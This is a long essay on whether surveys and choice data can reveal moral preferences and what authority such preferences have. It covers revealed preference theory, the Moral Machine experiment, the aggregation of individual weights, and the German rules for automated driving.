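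The reply works best when nobody could know the victim's identity. Suppose a pollutant kills only people with a rare gene, and a cheap blood test would identify them. If the finite value depends on ignorance, a regulator could keep down the cost assigned to the pollutant by not offering the test. The case against the pollutant would then be weaker because officials chose not to find out whom it would kill, which would be perverse.

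Economists who use the value of a statistical life can defend it more modestly, as a summary of how people trade money against small changes in their own safety. They never meant it as the worth of a person. A government that ignores these trade-offs may make people worse off by their own standards. Suppose 10,000 drivers would each pay up to $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and the government taxes each of them $2,000 for a crash barrier that does this. The barrier prevents one expected death, but every driver would rather have kept the money, and the government would need a good reason to overrule them all.

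This argument is strong when the people who pay for the safety also benefit from it and understand the risk. If drivers pay and pedestrians benefit, what drivers would pay for their own safety is not enough to decide the question, which is now about what some people owe to others. The defence also rules out the moral reading, because if the figure was never meant as the worth of a person, it can't show that Americans regard a death as exactly 333 times as bad as a minor injury.

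### What a choice leaves out

Amartya Sen gave a more general reason for caution in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists used a single ranking of options to describe a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual choices, although these can differ. He also distinguished two ways in which concern for others affects what people do. You act from sympathy if knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick and you try to stop it for that reason. You act from commitment if knowing about it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Sympathy is compatible with pursuing your own welfare, because you feel better when the torture stops, but commitment can lead you to choose something you expect to be worse for you. Sen described this as choosing against your own preference.

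A choice does not show which motive produced it. Two participants in the study by FeldmanHall and colleagues might each have spent £8 to reduce the shocks, one because she could not bear to watch the video and the other because she thought it wrong to profit from someone's pain. A researcher would assign them the same trade-off between money and pain. The researcher could tell them apart by turning off the video. The first participant might then keep her money, but the second would have no reason to change her decision.

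Sen also thought that people can rank their own preference rankings. Someone may act on one set of priorities but believe that it would be morally better to act on another. The second set is close to a moral commitment and is hard to discover from behaviour alone. Sen saw no reason to rely only on behaviour, since we can also ask people what they think.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), agrees that choices do not define preferences but disagrees with Sen about what preferences are. For Hausman, they are total comparative evaluations, which take into account everything that matters to a person, including moral duties. A chemist might turn down an extra $20,000 a year because she will not work on weapons. Sen could say that she acts against her preference, if the weapons job would have been better for her. Hausman would say that she prefers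 to refuse, all things considered. They can agree about her reasons, so this part of the dispute is largely about the word "preference". But a preference in Hausman's sense may owe as much to self-interest as to morality.

Hausman's main argument against revealed preference is that we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the person believed about the options. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, which does not show that he prefers death to a life with her. The same problem arises with the roofer who underestimates his risk and with a student who presses the button thinking that the shock is probably fake.

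Johanna Thoma, in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), accepts that beliefs matter but denies that this defeats the theory. In her view, economists need to refer to beliefs when they describe the options, but can still treat preferences as patterns in people's choices between options described this way. Romeo's choice does reveal that he preferred death to what he took to be a life without Juliet. Likewise, the roofer preferred the extra $1,000 to avoiding what he took to be a risk of 1 in 20,000. The choices of Sen's dinner guest, who never takes the largest slice, are also easier to describe if the options include how each slice compares with the rest.

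If Thoma is right, economists can use revealed preferences without deciding what goes on in people's minds when they choose. That helps them predict how many people will accept a dangerous job at a given wage, but it is less helpful for finding out what those people are morally committed to. An economist can record that the chemist prefers the job with the lower salary, as she understands the two jobs, and remain neutral about whether she objects to weapons or to the longer commute. To find out, someone would have to ask her or offer her a weapons job closer to home.

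## Whose morality does a population average describe?

Researchers rarely study one person closely enough to understand a decision like the chemist's. More often, they pool the choices of hundreds or millions of people and estimate a single set of weights for all of them. This does little harm if people have similar priorities, but if they disagree, the pooled weights can describe a morality that nobody holds, just as averaging one respondent's inconsistent answers can produce a ranking they never gave.

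### An average that fits nobody

Suppose 100 people take a survey about road accidents. Each question offers a lawful and an unlawful outcome, which differ by one death or four. The lawful outcome has fewer deaths in half of the questions and more in the other half. Sixty people always choose the outcome with fewer deaths, and forty always choose the lawful outcome. If we fit one logit model to all the answers, each death gets a weight of about −0.58 and lawfulness a weight of about 1.34.

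| Outcome with fewer deaths | People who choose it | Share the pooled model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One death fewer, lawful | 100% | 87% |
| Four deaths fewer, lawful | 100% | 97% |
| One death fewer, unlawful | 60% | 32% |
| Four deaths fewer, unlawful | 60% | 73% |

The model's weights are 1.34 for lawfulness and 0.58 for each death, so lawfulness counts as much as about 2.3 deaths. Under these weights, it is better to break the law to save three people, but not to save two. None of the 100 respondents would make this trade-off. Sixty would break the law to save one person, and the other forty would not break it to save any number. The weights also favor obeying the law when only one life is at stake, which most respondents reject.

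A researcher could spot the problem here because the share of people who break the law stays at 60% however many lives doing so saves. The problem is much harder to spot in a survey with many features and few repeated questions.

### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to measure a population's moral preferences is the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by people from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the participant chooses which of two groups of one to five characters it will kill. The 20 characters include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a criminal and a dog.

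The experiment makes nine comparisons. Six concern the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each character comparison and one with random characters. The three situational features vary throughout.

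Awad and colleagues report an average marginal component effect for each comparison, which is the difference between how often visitors spare characters with a feature and how often they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age the effect is 0.49. Since one group always dies, this means visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. For staying on course the effect is only 0.06, or 53% against 47%. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young. Visitors also favoured women, athletes and executives, but less strongly.

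The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence, including France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women. Some of the variation correlated with social conditions. For example, visitors from countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally.

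These clusters group countries by their averages, so they do not show how much people within a country agree. The visitors were also not a random sample of their countries. They chose to visit the site, about 70% were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data, most effects hardly changed. But this correction is valid only if, for example, older women who visited the site think like older women who did not.

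Calculating a global average also requires deciding how much each country counts, and no amount of data can settle which average describes the world's morality. The published figures count each decision equally, so countries with many visitors count for more. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting by population would give India and China a large share of the result. Awad and colleagues call each option justifiable and open to criticism.

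The format of the questions may also have created some of the preferences. A visitor who thought the car should ignore age and sex could not say so in any single dilemma. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-type dilemmas. They base this on several studies with a revised format.

### Neither a weight nor a verdict

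The effect of 0.49 for youth comes from age dilemmas, which have equal numbers of characters on both sides. A visitor who always saves the larger group and uses age only to break ties would spare the young in every one of these dilemmas. Her choices would give the largest possible effect of 1, yet she would never let one extra person die for the sake of youth. We therefore cannot work out from the effect how many older people visitors would sacrifice for one child, which is what a trade-off weight is supposed to measure.

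An average effect can also be the opposite of what most people prefer. Suppose 60 visitors in 100 lean slightly towards passengers and spare them 55% of the time, while the other 40 always spare pedestrians. Pedestrians then survive in 67% of cases (0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 100%) and passengers in 33%. The effect is 0.34 in favour of pedestrians, although most visitors lean towards passengers. This can happen because the average depends on both how many people hold a preference and how consistently they act on it.

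The average also depends on the mix of dilemmas, so it can change even if no visitor changes their mind. In the main data, an all-male group always faced an all-female one, and young characters always faced older ones. Awad and colleagues note that if dilemmas with similar groups on both sides were equally represented, the effects of five comparisons would be about half as large.

Awad and colleagues compared subgroups by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion among the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey about themselves. The average preference never reversed between subgroups. Both men and women favoured female characters, for instance. This is some evidence that demographic groups do not hold opposite preferences, but each subgroup's result is also an average. If the sixty who count deaths and the forty who follow the law had the same proportion of men and women, comparing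 the sexes would not reveal their disagreement.

### A price for people who refuse to name one

*Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs* (Filippin and Mantovani, 2025) shows what happens to people who refuse to trade lives against jobs at all. The study surveyed 2,490 people online in December 2021, split equally between Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant made 25 choices between two scenarios for their own country, which differed in the number of Covid deaths and jobs lost. The number of jobs lost for each life saved ranged from a quarter of a job to 100 jobs. Participants chose the scenario with fewer deaths 92% of the time at the lowest number and 40% of the time at the highest.

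| | Italy | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices for fewer deaths | 60% | 68% | 73% |
| Participants who always chose fewer deaths | 15% | 34% | 31% |
| Jobs equal to one life, on average | 10.7 | 14.6 | 19.0 |

The last row comes from what Filippin and Mantovani call a representative respondent, a single set of preferences that they fitted to many people's choices. Their main estimates leave out participants whose choices never changed with the number of jobs at stake per life. The British figure of 14.6 jobs therefore omits about a third of the British sample, who never accepted an extra death for any number of jobs in the survey. The order of the countries also depends on the measure, since the British were slightly more likely than the Americans to refuse every trade but gave up fewer jobs per life when they did trade.

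Including the people who never reacted to the exchange rate between lives and jobs changes the result considerably. For the three countries together, the weight on deaths is 0.95 without them and 0.98 with them, out of a total of 1 for deaths and jobs. Where the model's two quantities balance, this small difference in weights raises the implied rate from 19 jobs per life (0.95/0.05) to 49 (0.98/0.02). The lower rate leaves out people who may think lives must not be traded for jobs, while the higher rate treats them as willing to make that trade at some rate.

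Each country's average also hides political disagreement. In the United States, left-wing participants chose fewer deaths 15 percentage points more often than right-wing ones, compared with 7 points in the United Kingdom. The samples also did not represent the three populations. The average Italian participant was 28.7 years old and the average British one 40.3. Adjusting for measured differences did not remove the gaps between countries, but the participants may have differed in ways that were not measured.

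### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Weights on outcomes can also fail to show what people think about the rules that produce those outcomes. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America to imagine serving on an ethics committee. They judged ten pairs of patients, who differed at random in eight features, and recommended which patient in each pair should get the only available ventilator. Afterwards they rated the fairness of eight general procedures from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair).

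A patient with an 80% chance of survival was 29.9 percentage points more likely to get the ventilator than one with a 20% chance. Being 75 instead of 25 lowered a patient's chances of getting it by 28.3 points. Having children raised those chances by 9.4 points, and being vaccinated raised them by 7.7. Already being on the ventilator made no difference, and having a disability had no significant effect.

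The ratings of procedures are partly consistent with these choices. Giving priority to the patients most likely to survive had the highest average rating, at 5.0. The effect of an 80% chance of survival was 31.6 points larger among people who thought this procedure fair than among those who thought it unfair. The average effect of 29.9 points therefore combines a large group that cared a lot about survival with a small one that cared much less.

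But participants also gave treating the sickest first an average rating of 4.2. When one patient has an 80% chance of survival and the other has 20%, the two procedures tend to favour different patients. The weight on survival shows which consideration usually decided the choice, but it doesn't show that many people also saw merit in the other one.

Participants' ratings of rules and their choices differ most clearly on the lottery. They rated random selection the least fair of the eight procedures, with an average of 2.4, yet 61.6% chose a lottery at least once in the last five pairs, where it was an option. These answers may be consistent, because Keßler and Krumpal described the procedure as ignoring all individual characteristics, and someone can reject that as a general rule but still want to draw lots between two similar patients. We could not learn this from a weight vector, because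 it covers only patients' features, not a rule about when to stop weighing them and draw lots.

### Models with more than one set of weights

The usual statistical remedy is to let the weights differ between people. A latent class model divides respondents into a few groups, estimates a set of weights for each group and calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group. With two classes and enough answers from each person, it could separate the sixty people who count deaths from the forty who follow the law.

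Another kind of model assumes that weights vary smoothly across the population and estimates their centre and spread. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes an analysis of the Moral Machine along these lines, in which Kim and colleagues inferred probability distributions over the values that visitors place on different victims.

Both remedies depend on assumptions about how people differ. If we score the importance of lawfulness as 0 for the sixty and 1 for the forty, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation would place about 45% of people between 0.2 and 0.8, although nobody scores in that range. Latent classes suit this example better, but the researcher must choose the number of classes, and two classes may differ only in how consistently their members choose.

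If the assumptions are right, these models describe a population's moral views well, because they can identify two moralities in it instead of one. They do not determine which of the two a self-driving car should follow.

### Averaging the voters

To get a single rule from many people, researchers can learn a weight vector for each person and then combine the vectors. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with Moral Machine data from 1,303,778 people. They describe the method as voting, but they average the vectors across the population, and the self-driving car chooses the option with the higher total under that average. The data contain about 14 choices per person, which is very few for estimating someone's weights when there are 20 types of character alone. Noothigattu and colleagues also could not check the result against what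 all these people would have decided together, because nobody knows that.

Averaging works well for some questions, such as the weight of an ox. In a guessing contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, the mean of the visitors' guesses was very close to the true weight. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that morality is not like the weight of an ox. Galton's visitors were all estimating one number, so their errors could cancel out. The sixty and the forty both deny that there is a rate of 2.3 deaths, so their answers are not opposite errors in estimating it.

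Averaging vectors also assumes that people's weights are comparable, but people who choose more consistently have larger weights and so would influence the average more. We can scale every vector to the same length, but a vector's length depends on the units of the features.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that averaging is unfair to minorities even when all vectors have the same length. They consider two groups whose members agree completely among themselves. If the minority is a share α of the population, the average is:

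θ_C = α × θ_minority + (1 − α) × θ_majority

Only the direction of θ_C affects the verdicts. If the differences between options are spread evenly in all directions, two vectors disagree in a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The minority therefore prevails in a share of the disputed dilemmas equal to the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. For a minority of 40%, this gives:

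| Angle between the two groups' vectors | Disputed dilemmas that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 39.8% |
| 90° | 37.4% |
| 150° | 25.5% |
| 170° | 11.0% |

A minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart, so the people who disagree most with the majority benefit least from taking part. The shortfall can be even larger in real dilemmas. For example, the sixty and the forty have vectors at 90 degrees, and their average gives each death a weight of 0.6 and lawfulness a weight of 0.4. Outcomes in our survey always differ by at least one death, so the majority would win every dispute.

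So far everyone has been honest. Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens when groups can misreport their weights. Let the first number in each vector be the weight on saving lives and the second the weight on lawfulness, so that the majority's true vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1). If the majority pretends to favour lawbreaking and reports (0.745, −0.667), the average becomes:

0.6 × (0.745, −0.667) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.447, 0)

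Lawfulness now has no weight, and the minority cannot improve its position by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome like this one, where neither group would gain by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and almost directly opposed, there is no stable outcome. For a minority of 40%, this happens once the angle between the groups reaches about 138 degrees.

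The strategic result rests on the strong assumptions that the groups report their vectors directly and know each other's size and reports. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered random dilemmas and probably weren't trying to shift the average. Strategic answering would be a more realistic worry in a public consultation that everyone knew would determine how cars behave, especially if campaigners told people how to answer. The first result doesn't require dishonesty, although the exact shares depend on having two uniform groups and an even spread of dilemmas.

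### Other ways to combine people's weights

Instead of averaging the vectors, we could use each person's own model to predict their vote in every new dilemma, and follow the majority. We would no longer be inventing a rate of exchange, but the sixty would outvote the forty whenever the two groups disagreed. With three or more options, majority votes can also form a cycle, as can the choices of a person who switches between several rankings.

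Taking the middle value of each weight is harder to manipulate than averaging. But Feffer and colleagues point out that with two groups, the result is just the majority's weights, even when everyone is honest. In more divided populations, it can also produce a set of weights that nobody holds. If three people each care about a different feature and give the other two a weight of zero, the middle value of every weight is zero.

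A proportional rule aims to let a group that makes up 40% of the population win 40% of the disputes. The simplest version picks one person at random and follows that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, because any report might become the rule for everyone. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person selected. If cars drew a new person for each accident, two pedestrians in identical situations could also be treated differently because of the draw.

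We can avoid the lottery by choosing a fixed vector that lies 40% of the way from the majority's direction to the minority's. If the groups are 90 degrees apart, this vector is 36 degrees from the majority's direction, compared with about 34 for the plain average. The minority then wins exactly 40% of disputes, if the dilemmas are spread as evenly as the calculation assumes. But lawfulness now counts for about 0.73 of a death, a rate that neither group holds. The two groups might still agree to it after discussion, which Feffer and colleagues recommend alongside any voting rule. In that case the weights would describe a compromise between two moralities.

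## What authority do a population's preferences have over what ought to be done?

If two groups agree on a compromise, it has some authority because the people who must live with it have accepted it. A survey result has no such authority on its own. People who want to move from preferences to policy often rely on an inference like this:

Most people weigh X above Y.

Therefore, we ought to weigh X above Y.

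Most people can prefer something that ought not to be done, as when most respondents discount the deaths of a despised minority. Surveying more people would only measure more precisely what people think. David Hume remarked in 1740 that writers on morality tend to move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

What most people prefer is not always what ought to be done, since a prejudice can be widespread. An argument from a population's preferences to what ought to be done therefore needs a more careful premise than "we ought to weigh things as most people do". There are four candidates: that many people's judgements are evidence of what is right, that morality consists in attitudes people share, that citizens are entitled to decide the rules that bind them, and that rules work only if people accept them. The first two could show that a child's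 death is worse than an old man's. The last two could only show which rule officials ought to adopt, and officials may sometimes be right to adopt a rule that gets the moral question wrong.

### Many judgements as evidence

Moral philosophers routinely use intuitions about cases as evidence, and it would be odd if only their intuitions counted. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue that the public's intuitions can also help to justify a policy, unless they turn out to come from prejudice or bias. They add that an intuition is often thought to have more support if people in different cultures share it.

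A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives this idea a mathematical form. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each person independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. The chance that a majority of three people is right is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

With more people, the chance approaches certainty. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the same reasoning works in reverse, and a majority of 101 people is wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem also fails when people share a bias:

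| Number of people | Majority is right, independent judgements | Majority is right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

In the last column, each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But on one question in five, a prejudice or a misleading wording lowers everyone's chance of being right to 40%, while on the other four it is 65%. The majority of a large group is then nearly always wrong on the misleading questions and nearly always right on the rest. Beyond the first hundred or so people, a bigger sample adds almost nothing, so in this respect the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions are hardly better evidence than a few hundred.

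Most people could plausibly share a moral bias. Savulescu and colleagues mention views about the subordinate role of women and the treatment of heretics that were once almost universal. Agreement between cultures makes local prejudice a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bias that most human beings share. Future people may come to see our preference for humans over animals as such a bias.

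We also have no independent way to find out whether people are right more than half the time, because nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions. We could test people on cases that now seem settled, such as slavery, but they may get those right only because they grew up after the argument was over. Wide agreement is still some evidence for a verdict, such as that a child should be saved before an 80-year-old, especially once researchers have looked for known biases and found none. But a majority could be right about that verdict and wrong about how much more weight the child's life should get.

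### The right to decide

The democratic argument doesn't require citizens to be good judges. People disagree about whom a car should spare, but the car has to do something, and they will all share the road with it. If officials impose their own view, they treat everyone else's as if it didn't count. Savulescu and colleagues hold that in a liberal democracy a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having a role in shaping it. They add that when officials choose between policies, a match with public preferences counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

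Answering a survey is different from making a decision. In a referendum, voters know that a law depends on the result, can hear the arguments on both sides, and can campaign to reverse it later. Visitors to the Moral Machine, most of them young men, only answered questions on a website. An elected parliament could ignore their answers without depriving citizens of anything they are entitled to.

Proper votes also have limited authority. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, imagine a population in which 70% of people are elderly and most vote for cars to spare the elderly. They doubt that a majority's judgement deserves respect when it is directed against a specific minority. In a constitutional democracy, fundamental rights are supposed to block such laws. A minority needs that protection even more if officials average people's weights, because it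 then wins fewer disputes than its size would suggest. But an appeal to rights settles the matter only if we know what the rights are, and people disagree about whether an old person has a right that a car ignore her age.

Where the democratic argument succeeds, it shows that officials ought to apply the rule the public has chosen, but not that the rule is right. A voter on the losing side can consistently accept the law's authority and still believe that it is unjust.

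### Morality as shared attitudes

Metaethical relativism would narrow the gap between what a population prefers and what ought to be done. Paulo and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Pölzler, who describes relativism as the view that the truth of moral judgements depends on the beliefs, traditions or sentiments of individuals or groups. If that is right, a survey of a group's sentiments may measure what makes moral judgements true for that group. Relativism also explains why societies disagree without supposing that most of them have missed some moral fact. According to Pölzler, the opposing view, that a single true morality applies to everyone, is much more controversial than people commonly think.

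Relativism has an awkward consequence if the majority's attitudes make moral judgements true. The first people to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it were then mistaken, and became right only when enough others agreed with them. It is also unclear which group's attitudes count. In the Moral Machine data, France belongs to the Southern cluster, where the preference for sparing women was stronger. A French car crossing into a neighbouring country in the Western cluster would have to give a female passenger's life a different weight, and she may identify more with her church or profession than with either country.

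A relativist can answer that what matters is the attitudes people would have if they were better informed and more consistent, rather than their current ones. This brings the view close to constructivism, which holds that moral truths are whatever people would agree to under suitable conditions. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who defends slavery would be less likely to support it behind the veil, because they might turn out to be a slave.

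Researchers can imitate the veil of ignorance in a survey. Savulescu and colleagues describe an "Intensive Care Lifeboat" study in which participants chose which of two infants to save when resources were scarce. Participants favoured the infant with the longer life expectancy when the difference was large, but tended to prefer tossing a coin when the choice was between 40 years and 41. Such answers seem closer to what a constructivist wants than reactions to a crash on a screen are.

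But someone has to decide what the veil hides. People who don't know their own age, but do know that one victim has 60 years left and the other has five, will probably choose to save the one with 60. If the veil also hides how much life each victim has left, they have no reason to. Whether people should know the remaining years or would be biased by them is a moral question that has to be settled before the survey begins. Under constructivism, then, preference data can be evidence of what people would accept under the right conditions, but it can't establish what those conditions are.

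### Rules that people will follow

According to Paulo and colleagues, the Moral Machine researchers assumed that ethicists' recommendations would be "useless" if they differed too much from what ordinary people want. There is a serious argument for this assumption. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and the morally best rule for crashes would prevent ten more. If that rule deters one driver in ten from using the cars, they will prevent only 909 deaths, fewer than they would under a worse rule that everyone accepts.

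The worry is realistic. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey by the Moral Machine group, in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. Yet on a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice them. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the greatest number.

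The pragmatic argument is about the effects of a rule, though, and it would apply equally to a prejudice. If patients refused to be treated by foreign doctors, a hospital might have to take that into account, but the refusal wouldn't show that the patients were right. Officials can also change what people accept, for example by explaining the rule or subsidising the cars. Savulescu and colleagues think that the state may even use coercion to overcome people's reluctance. And what people will tolerate is different from what they prefer. Someone who would rather spare the child may be willing to ride in a car that ignores age. To use the pragmatic argument, researchers would need to ask people which rules would make them refuse to buy or ride in the car, which the Moral Machine did not do.

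### Consulting without deferring

The moral philosopher John Harris criticized the Moral Machine, comparing it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. Its creators claim less than this suggests. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they write that nobody should translate the preferences directly into policy or hand them to engineers to code into cars. They want the data to inform experts, who could use it to anticipate public reactions and prepare explanations for decisions that go against public opinion. Public opinion could also serve as a tiebreaker when experts can't agree.

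Most of this needs only the pragmatic premise and is hard to object to. Using public opinion to break ties between experts is a stronger proposal than it looks. Experts are most likely to be divided on the hardest questions, so public opinion would settle the cases in which the moral stakes are least clear. Its authority to do so would have to come from the democratic argument or from the idea that agreement is evidence.

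Savulescu and colleagues base a more detailed procedure on reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls proposed that we begin with considered judgements, made in circumstances suited to moral thinking, and look for principles that explain and extend them. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, we revise one or the other until everything fits. Rawls's method is usually understood as one for individuals, but their collective version starts from the judgements of a whole population.

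Researchers first check that the sample represents the population, that respondents understood the question and had time to reflect, and that the results do not depend on wording or order. Where possible, they should also compare what people say with what they do. For example, Savulescu and colleagues write that fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while more than 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do so. But women who would never end a pregnancy may be less likely to take the test, and those who do end one may act out of fear or a lack of support. Correcting stated preferences to match behaviour can therefore replace people's moral views with the effects of who took the test and the pressures they faced.

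Next, citizens' juries discuss the remaining preferences, if this is feasible, and then a group of policymakers and experts compares each preference with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy, because more people can accept the justification and because we don't know which theory is true. If most reasonable theories reject a preference, the group drops it, however popular it is. If the theories are divided, Savulescu and colleagues offer no formula, but suggest giving more weight to the theories that better reflect the public's views.

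They illustrate the procedure with self-driving cars and three theories. The table summarises their discussion, including a preference about disability that they take from other research.

| Public preference | Kantian equality | Utilitarianism | Contractualism (veil of ignorance) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, in its strict form | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
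| Save the young | Against | For | Plausibly for, if the difference is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save people without a disability | Against | Depends on how the disability affects well-being | Perhaps for, if the disability is very severe | Needs more evidence |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |

The result for women shows that the method can overrule the public and give a reason for doing so. The other rows depend heavily on how we count theories. Utilitarians disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasure or in getting what one wants. If we counted these as two theories, one more theory would support saving the young, even though no one had made a new argument. Savulescu and colleagues try to list only theories that remain serious candidates after decades of criticism, but that does not tell us whether two related views count as one theory or two.

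### When the plain sum is the default

A similar idea has been in use in health policy since the 1990s. Officials use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which measures healthy life lost to illness and early death, to compare diseases and decide which treatments are worth their cost. In 1996 Christopher Murray, who helped develop the DALY, proposed a "filtered consensus" for deciding which moral values to build into it. In a passage that Schroeder quotes, Murray says that we should take a value seriously if many people still hold it after deliberation, then investigate why they hold it, and include it if their reasons are persuasive and do not violate certain ideals.

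Murray considered whether the DALY should account for how health is distributed between people. He cited a good deal of evidence that most people think distribution matters, but left distribution out of the measure because he found the evidence on how it matters too conflicting. Schroeder objects that this makes the plain sum the default, which can be kept without the consensus required to change it, even though most experts and members of the public think the sum leaves out something important.

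A measure that includes only the weights people agree on can produce a result they all reject. Suppose one programme would prevent the loss of 1,000 healthy years among healthy people, and another would prevent the loss of 950 among the sickest. Everyone agrees that a year should count for more when it goes to the sickest, but some say 10% more and others 50% more. Because there is no consensus on the number, the measure gives no extra weight, and the first programme wins by 1,000 to 950. All the participants reject this result, since even 10% extra would have given the second programme 1,045.

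Murray could reply that the DALY only measures health, and that officials can still consider distribution separately. Schroeder accepts part of this in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*. Measuring flats in square metres does not imply that a metre of cupboard is worth as much as a metre of kitchen, but choosing a flat by size alone does treat them as equal. Schroeder's other paper reports that officials often base decisions on such analyses without fully understanding what the figures leave out. When they do, they make the same mistake with people's health as someone who chooses a flat by size alone.

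The early DALY included some moral values. In the study for 1990, the value of a year of health was zero at birth, rose quickly to a peak at 25 and then declined. The developers justified this by saying that the well-being of some age groups helps the rest of society to flourish. The study's figure of 28 million years of life lost to malaria was therefore a total of weighted years, not actual ones. Later versions dropped the age weights, on the grounds that the DALY should be strictly a measure of health.

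Public judgements still enter the measure at another point. For the 2010 study, researchers asked members of the public in diverse communities to judge how much health people lose to various conditions, as *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012) describes. That is a more modest use of public opinion than asking whose health matters more. Respondents may know something about what it is like to be blind or in pain, so their answers can be useful even if they have no moral authority.

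### The young and the German rule

Age is also where the Moral Machine's visitors disagree most clearly with an official body. Visitors spared the younger group about three-quarters of the time. In June 2017 the German government's Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving, whose members included law professors, car executives and a bishop, published 20 rules. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Two months later, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules.

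The public may not disagree with the commission. Paulo and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray asked participants to choose between saving children and saving the elderly, 96.1% chose the children. When participants could also choose to treat both equally, only 22.2% chose the children and 77.3% chose equality. The equality option was the only one that did not mention killing, which probably made it more attractive. In a second study without this flaw, 38.8% chose to save the young and 61.1% chose equality.

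Awad and colleagues replied with unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their session, visitors could use sliders to correct the priorities their choices implied, and could move a slider to the middle to show that age should not matter. Of the 585,531 participants offered the sliders, more than 99% moved at least one, but the preference for the young remained strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict choices they had just made. They also point out that "equality" could mean either ignoring age or drawing lots. The German rule requires the car to ignore age, so researchers should ask people about that directly.

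Suppose they did, and most people still wanted cars to spare the young. To rebut the commission, defenders of the preference would have to explain why age differs from sex or race. A good answer is that everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later. Suppose every crash involves a 20-year-old with 60 years left and a 70-year-old with 15 left, and people face the same small risk of such a crash at both ages. If the car ignores age and each victim has a 50% chance of dying, a person loses an average of 30 years in a crash at 20 and 7.5 years in a crash at 70, for a total of 37.5. If the car always spares the younger person, the losses are zero at 20 and 15 years at 70. Anyone who lives their whole life under that rule can therefore expect to gain from it.

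According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Harris himself proposed a related idea, that everyone should get a "fair innings" of around 70 years. Someone who accepts this has a reason, independent of anyone's preferences, to spare the 20-year-old. But the same source also attributes to Harris the view that everyone's wish for a long and good life has an equal claim, which seems to favour ignoring age.

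Defenders of the German rule also need an argument, because experts' rejection of a preference doesn't prove it wrong any more than its popularity proves it right. The commission does offer reasons, holding that the individual is "sacrosanct" and that a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others. Yet the rule allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, and the Moral Machine's creators think this contradicts the ban on sacrificing one to save several. The commission argues that such programming may be justified if it lowers the risk to every road user equally before anyone knows who will be hurt, just as compulsory vaccination can be in everyone's interest although it harms a few.

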